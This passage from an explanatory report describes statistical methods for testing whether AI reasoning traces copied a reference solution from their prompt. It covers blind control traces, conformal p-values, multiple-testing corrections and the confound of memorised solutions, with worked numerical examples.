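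Using a different developer's model as a control solves only part of the problem. On HELM, sharing a developer raised agreement on wrong answers by only about two percentage points after Kim and colleagues adjusted for accuracy. More accurate models agreed more on their mistakes, even across developers. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more similar as capability increases. One possible reason is that strong models mostly fail on questions with a very tempting wrong answer. Errors in the answer key could have the same effect, because two good models would both give the true answer and be marked wrong.

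Some shared errors do reveal a connection between models. Two Llama models, one of which Meta built from the other's language model, gave the same answer to 97 percent of the HELM questions that both missed. For Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, the figure was 99.87 percent, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two. Agreement that close may well come from a common origin in training, but that would not show whether a trace copied from its prompt.

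Models can also agree on wrong whole numbers. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues gave two weaker models the same partial AIME trace, made them answer at once, and accepted the first answer on which both agreed. Accuracy was 27 percentage points lower than that of the model that wrote the trace, so the two must often have agreed on a wrong number. Both had read the same partial trace, which may have contained a tempting intermediate result. Similarly, two solvers could make the same mistake by misreading the same ambiguous problem statement.

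However, most of this evidence concerns wrong final answers, which a developer's filter removes. The remaining errors are in the steps, and many are not ones that independent solvers would be likely to make. Suppose the reference solution to the coloured cubes problem misprints 420 as 402 but still gives the correct total of 1,260. A solver who had not seen it would have no reason to write 280 + 402 + 560 = 1,260. A trace containing that line is strong evidence that the model copied it or recalled a published solution with the same misprint.

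## Setting thresholds with traces that cannot have copied

Most matches are weaker evidence of copying than a shared misprint, so to judge them an auditor needs to know how closely uncopied traces match the same reference solution. The auditor can measure this with blind traces, which had no reference solution to copy from. In a matched comparison, the auditor scores a set of blind traces, called matched controls, with the same detector and cleaning steps as the suspect trace, and flags the suspect trace only if its score stands out from theirs.

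A detector's results are hard to interpret without controls. In *Learning from Repaired Reasoning*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B answer each of the 30 AIME 2024 problems four times with a worked solution in the prompt and four times without one. The solution raised accuracy from 71.7 to 99.2 percent. They then used a second model to find responses that took a necessary conclusion from the solution without deriving or checking it. Counting those responses as incorrect lowered the score to 75.8 percent, so the second model must have flagged 28 of the 119 correct responses.

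However, Shen and colleagues did not run this check on the responses that Qwen3-4B wrote without the solution. Models also skip steps when they haven't seen a solution, so the check might have flagged some of these responses, and every such flag would have been a false positive. Controls matter for responses that merely leave out a step, but not for those that cite the solution, such as one that accepts a count of 56 "since the reference solution says this is the case".

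### The conformal test

Cooper and colleagues turn the matched comparison into a conformal test, which has a false-positive rate that the user chooses in advance. They use it to detect memorised text, but it works with any score. For a suspect text and N controls, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the suspect) / (N + 1).

The user chooses a rate α, such as 1 percent, and flags the suspect if p is at most α. An uncopied text then has a probability of at most α of being flagged.

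If the suspect is just another uncopied text, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the N + 1 scores. With 99 controls, it has a 3 percent chance of ranking in the top three. Ties count in the suspect's favour, so they can only make false positives rarer.

This argument assumes that a suspect that did not copy is exchangeable with the controls, meaning that swapping their scores would not change the probabilities. The auditor must therefore select and score the controls in the same way as the suspect. The test doesn't assume that the scores follow any particular curve. In the programming course described earlier, staff fitted a curve and obtained p-values below 1 in 100,000 for a class of 425, whereas a conformal test with 424 controls could not give a p-value below 1 in 425.

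The auditor must also choose the similarity measure, the cleaning steps and α before seeing any scores. An auditor who tries five unrelated measures at 1 percent each and reports the lowest p-value will flag almost 5 percent of uncopied traces.

### Results with text the model had never seen

The Wikipedia experiment described earlier was a matched comparison of this kind. Cooper and colleagues used 5,000 passages from OLMo 2 32B's training data and 5,000 controls from entries dated 2024, after the training data ended. The table shows how often the model exactly reproduced the endings of these passages.

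| Length of ending | Seen in training | Controls | Control rate as a share of the training rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% | 24% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% | 5% |

The control rates include the extra 1 that the p-value formula adds, so 0.04 percent represents one control out of 5,000. That control contained text from before the cutoff, which the model had probably seen.

Cooper and colleagues also scored each ending by its probability instead of checking for an exact match. For a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, the probability threshold was 0.95 for 10-token endings but about 1 in 110,000 for 50-token endings, so each length needs its own threshold. After subtracting the false-positive rate, they identified 1.06 percent of the short endings and 2.64 percent of the long ones as memorised, although the model reproduced short endings far more often.

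The comparison also works when a high score has nothing to do with memorisation. In the test mentioned earlier, a version of OLMo 2 had to repeat passages from its prompt. It succeeded with 70.1 percent of passages from its training data and 70.6 percent of the others, so the comparison does not support a claim of memorisation.

Cooper and colleagues keep the prompt the same and change whether the model has seen the passage in training. An auditor looking for copied hints instead needs controls that keep the model and the problem the same but remove the hint.

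Controls that differ too much from the suspect can miss false positives. Schwarzschild and colleagues proposed in 2024 that a model has memorised a quotation if a shorter prompt can make the model produce it. They found no false positives on random strings and recent news articles, but they ran these controls on different models from those in their main results. Cooper and colleagues ran a modified version of the method on Llama 2 13B. It succeeded with a famous line by hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but also with a remark of similar length that basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training.

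### Dividing by a passage's general probability

Another approach uses other prompts for comparison instead of other texts. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, look for passages that a model finds likely only after the text that precedes them in the training data. For a passage s that follows the text p, they calculate

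P(s | p) / P(s),

where P(s | p) is the probability that the model continues p with s, and P(s) is the average probability of s after 5,000 other texts drawn at random from the training data. A passage counts as memorised if both P(s | p) and the ratio are high enough.

The name in "special prosecutor Leon Jaworski" has a ratio of only 3.0, because the model often produces it in other contexts. The name in "misguided members of the Autonomie Club" has a ratio of 3,358. Of the sequences that earlier methods would have counted as memorised, 55 to 90 percent failed the new test for the largest models that Tiwari and colleagues studied. In a set of sequences that each occurred only once in the training data, about 40 percent failed.

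The method takes little compute because it doesn't require training a second model without the passage. In a small experiment, Tiwari and colleagues did train such models for 50 passages, and the ratio correlated at 0.71 with the effect of removing the passage. But the method has no fixed false-positive rate. Its threshold is the average ratio for a set of endings known to be easy to predict, so some of those endings will normally exceed it.

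For traces, the ratio's main weakness is that it filters out phrases that are common everywhere, such as "let me check this result", but not innocent matches on the standard steps of a particular solution. Suppose a model writes "w² + 3w = 40" with probability 0.6 after the garden problem, and with an average probability of one in ten million after unrelated texts. The ratio is 6 million, so the equation would count as memorised, although most solvers would write it.

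An auditor who can run the model could instead compare the passage's probability with and without the hint, keeping the problem the same. The ratio of the two probabilities is the likelihood ratio for exposure to that hint. It is only 1.5 if the hint raises the probability of the equation from 0.6 to 0.9, but 500 if the hint raises the probability of an unusual sentence from 0.001 to 0.5. Tiwari and colleagues tested only models without the later training that produces reasoning models, so their thresholds would not carry over to reasoning models.

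### A worked example for one problem

Suppose an auditor has a suspect trace and generates 99 blind traces of the same problem with the same model, template and sampling settings. Each trace's score is the length of the longest run of words it shares with the reference solution, after excluding the problem statement. The suspect scores 14, which the auditor compares with the highest scores among the blind traces.

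| Rank among the blind traces | Longest shared run |
|---|---|
| 1 | 17 words |
| 2 | 14 words |
| 3 | 12 words |
| 4 | 11 words |
| 5 | 11 words |

Two blind traces match the reference at least as well as the suspect does, so p = (1 + 2)/100 = 0.03. The auditor flags the suspect at a false-positive rate of 5 percent, where the threshold is the fifth-highest control score (11 words), but not at 1 percent, where the threshold is the highest control score (17 words).

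A p-value of 0.03 means that 3 percent of traces that did not copy would score at least as high, so it does not imply a 97 percent probability that the model copied. Suppose the trace scores 14, 5 percent of all traces are copied, and 60 percent of copied traces would score at least 14. The likelihood ratio is 0.6/0.03, or 20, which raises the probability of copying from 5 percent to about 51 percent.

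The number of controls limits how small the p-value can be. Developers often sample a problem 16 times to measure its difficulty, as *Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) does. If an auditor uses those 16 blind traces as controls, the p-value cannot fall below 1/17, or about 0.06, even if the suspect is a verbatim copy and no control resembles the reference. Testing at the 1 percent level requires at least 99 controls, and testing at the 0.1 percent level requires at least 999.

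The controls also have to be separate attempts. Cutting one blind trace into 99 overlapping pieces doesn't produce 99 controls, because neighbouring pieces share most of their text. Running a model 99 times with settings that always give the same output doesn't produce 99 controls either.

Even with suitable controls, a threshold achieves the chosen false-positive rate only on average across the sets of controls that the auditor might have drawn. If the set drawn happens to score low, the threshold will be too low and the actual rate will be higher than the chosen one. If scores are independent and don't tie, Cooper and colleagues' formulas imply that a threshold set at the highest of 99 control scores has an actual false-positive rate above 3 percent about one time in 20. More controls reduce this uncertainty. With 5,000 controls and a target of 0.1 percent, the auditor can be 95 percent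 confident that the actual rate is no higher than 0.18 percent.

### Testing thousands of traces

Testing 10,000 uncopied traces at a 1 percent threshold produces about 100 false flags. The number can vary widely if many traces share controls, because p-values calculated from the same controls depend on one another, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains. If all 10,000 traces were solutions to one problem and shared 99 controls, the chance of more than 300 false flags would be about one in 20.

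The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of any false accusation by dividing the acceptable risk by the number of tests. To keep that chance below 5 percent for 10,000 traces, the auditor must test each trace at 0.0005 percent, which requires 199,999 controls.

Limiting the share of flags that are wrong is usually more practical. To keep that share to at most δ on average, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values of all J traces from smallest to largest, finds the largest r for which the r-th p-value is at most rδ/J, and flags the first r traces. According to Cooper and colleagues, *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) proves that this works even when all the p-values come from the same controls, provided that the scores don't tie or that ties are broken at random. Lengths of shared runs often tie, so an auditor would need to break ties at random.

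Suppose 500 of the 10,000 traces are copied and outscore every control, and the auditor wants at most 10 percent of flags to be wrong.

| Controls per problem | Smallest possible p-value | Traces with that p-value | Traces needed to flag any | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 0.01 | About 595 | 1,000 | No flags |
| 999 | 0.001 | About 510 | 100 | About 548 flags, 48 of them wrong |

With 99 controls per problem, the auditor finds nothing, even though all 500 copies scored higher than every control. Generating 999 blind traces as controls for every problem would take a lot of compute, but the auditor can avoid this by working in two stages. The auditor first generates 99 controls per problem and keeps only the traces that score higher than all of them. For the problems that remain, the auditor generates 999 new controls and flags a trace only if it scores higher than all of those too.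 An uncopied trace has at most a one in 1,000 chance of passing the second stage, so 10,000 uncopied traces would produce at most about ten false flags on average.

### Differences in difficulty and style

One objection is that comparable blind traces may not exist. Wu, Li and colleagues used reference solutions to generate traces only for problems that their model had solved in fewer than a quarter of its 16 attempts, so each problem had at most three correct blind traces. If the developer kept only correct traces, the controls should be correct too, and with three controls the p-value cannot fall below 0.25. Reaching a p-value of 0.01 requires at least 99 controls, which would take about 530 attempts at a success rate of 3 in 16 and about 99,000 at a rate of one in 1,000.

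Adding failed attempts to the controls would make the threshold too low, so a correct trace that was not copied could exceed it just by being correct.

The auditor could also take controls from similar problems. Cooper and colleagues accept looser controls where nothing better exists. For example, there are no new Sherlock Holmes stories by Arthur Conan Doyle to use as controls, so one might use other mysteries that the model has not seen, and report that choice with the result. For traces, the risk is that solutions to some problems are far more canonical than solutions to others. Suppose that 20 percent of blind traces exceed the threshold on one problem in 20, and none do on the rest. The average false-positive rate is 1 percent, but a supplier who specialises in the affected problems would face a rate of 20 percent.

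Hints can also change a trace's style. In *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces*, Mahdavi, Farhadi and colleagues (2026) had one model solve competition problems while a second model, which could see the reference solution, inserted hints whenever the first got stuck. They measured how unlikely each trace was under the solver's base model, using the average negative log-probability of its tokens. The median was 0.25 for ordinary traces, 0.29 for traces from the hinting process that had needed no hint, and 0.38 for traces with hints. Some of the difference may reflect difficulty, since the traces with hints came from problems where the solver got stuck.

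The conformal test's false-positive guarantee requires only that a blind suspect resemble the blind controls, so it holds even if exposed traces differ in style. But it does not cover an exposed trace that copied nothing. If seeing the answer makes a model write more directly, its trace may match a concise reference solution closely enough to be flagged without taking any wording from it.

A mismatch between the suspects and the controls is more serious. The developer may have used a different template or sampling temperature without the auditor knowing. The auditor can use the p-values as a rough check. Uncopied traces should have p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so if 5 percent of a batch is copied, about 47 percent of its traces should have p-values above 0.5. If only 20 percent do, either far more traces are copied than the auditor assumed or the controls are a poor match.

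### When the control model knows the reference solution

A model that saw the reference solution in training may reproduce it in a blind trace, which makes the trace a contaminated control in a test for memorisation. Contaminated controls raise the threshold, so the test misses real cases, but they do not create false positives. Cooper and colleagues found that 12 of their 5,000 Wikipedia controls contained text from before the cutoff. Removing those 12 raised the share of passages identified as memorised from 0.44 to 3.06 percent at the strictest setting.

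In an audit for copied hints, blind traces that recite the reference solution belong among the controls, because recall can produce a match without copying. If ten of 99 blind traces recite the published solution word for word, a suspect trace that does the same has a p-value of at least 0.11. The result is correctly inconclusive, because the auditor can't tell whether the suspect copied the solution from its prompt or recalled it.

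An auditor without access to the suspect's model may have to use blind traces from another model family, which may not recall the same solutions. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) compared models from three companies and found that the share of each book they reproduced correlated at 0.90 or higher between any two models. Cooper criticised this study for counting five-word matches without controls, so some of the agreement may be due to ordinary predictability. However, in a controlled experiment, *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (2026) found that small Pythia, OLMo-2 and Qwen-3 models trained on exactly the same data memorised entirely different examples.

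Popular books probably occur many times in training data, and solutions to famous competition problems may too, so different model families could well have memorized the same ones. An obscure solution may be memorized by only one family. If the control family hasn't memorized it, a suspect that reproduces it from training will look as if it copied. A flag based on another family's traces therefore does not rule out memorization.

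### Traces below the threshold

Cooper and colleagues stress that a score below the threshold is not evidence against memorisation. The same is true of copying. If 30 of 99 blind traces match a canonical reference solution perfectly, even a verbatim copy has a p-value of 0.31. A model can also rely on a hint and reword it.

Blind traces only show how often uncopied traces score high. To clear a trace, the auditor also needs to know how often copied traces score low, which requires scoring traces that are known to be copied. In the coding experiment with blind and exposed traces, finding no fragment of the reference solution was useful evidence against copying because only 7.9 percent of exposed traces lacked one. A score below a strict threshold is much weaker evidence. If 60 percent of copied traces and 99 percent of uncopied traces fall below the threshold, such a score lowers a 5 percent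 probability of copying only to about 3 percent.
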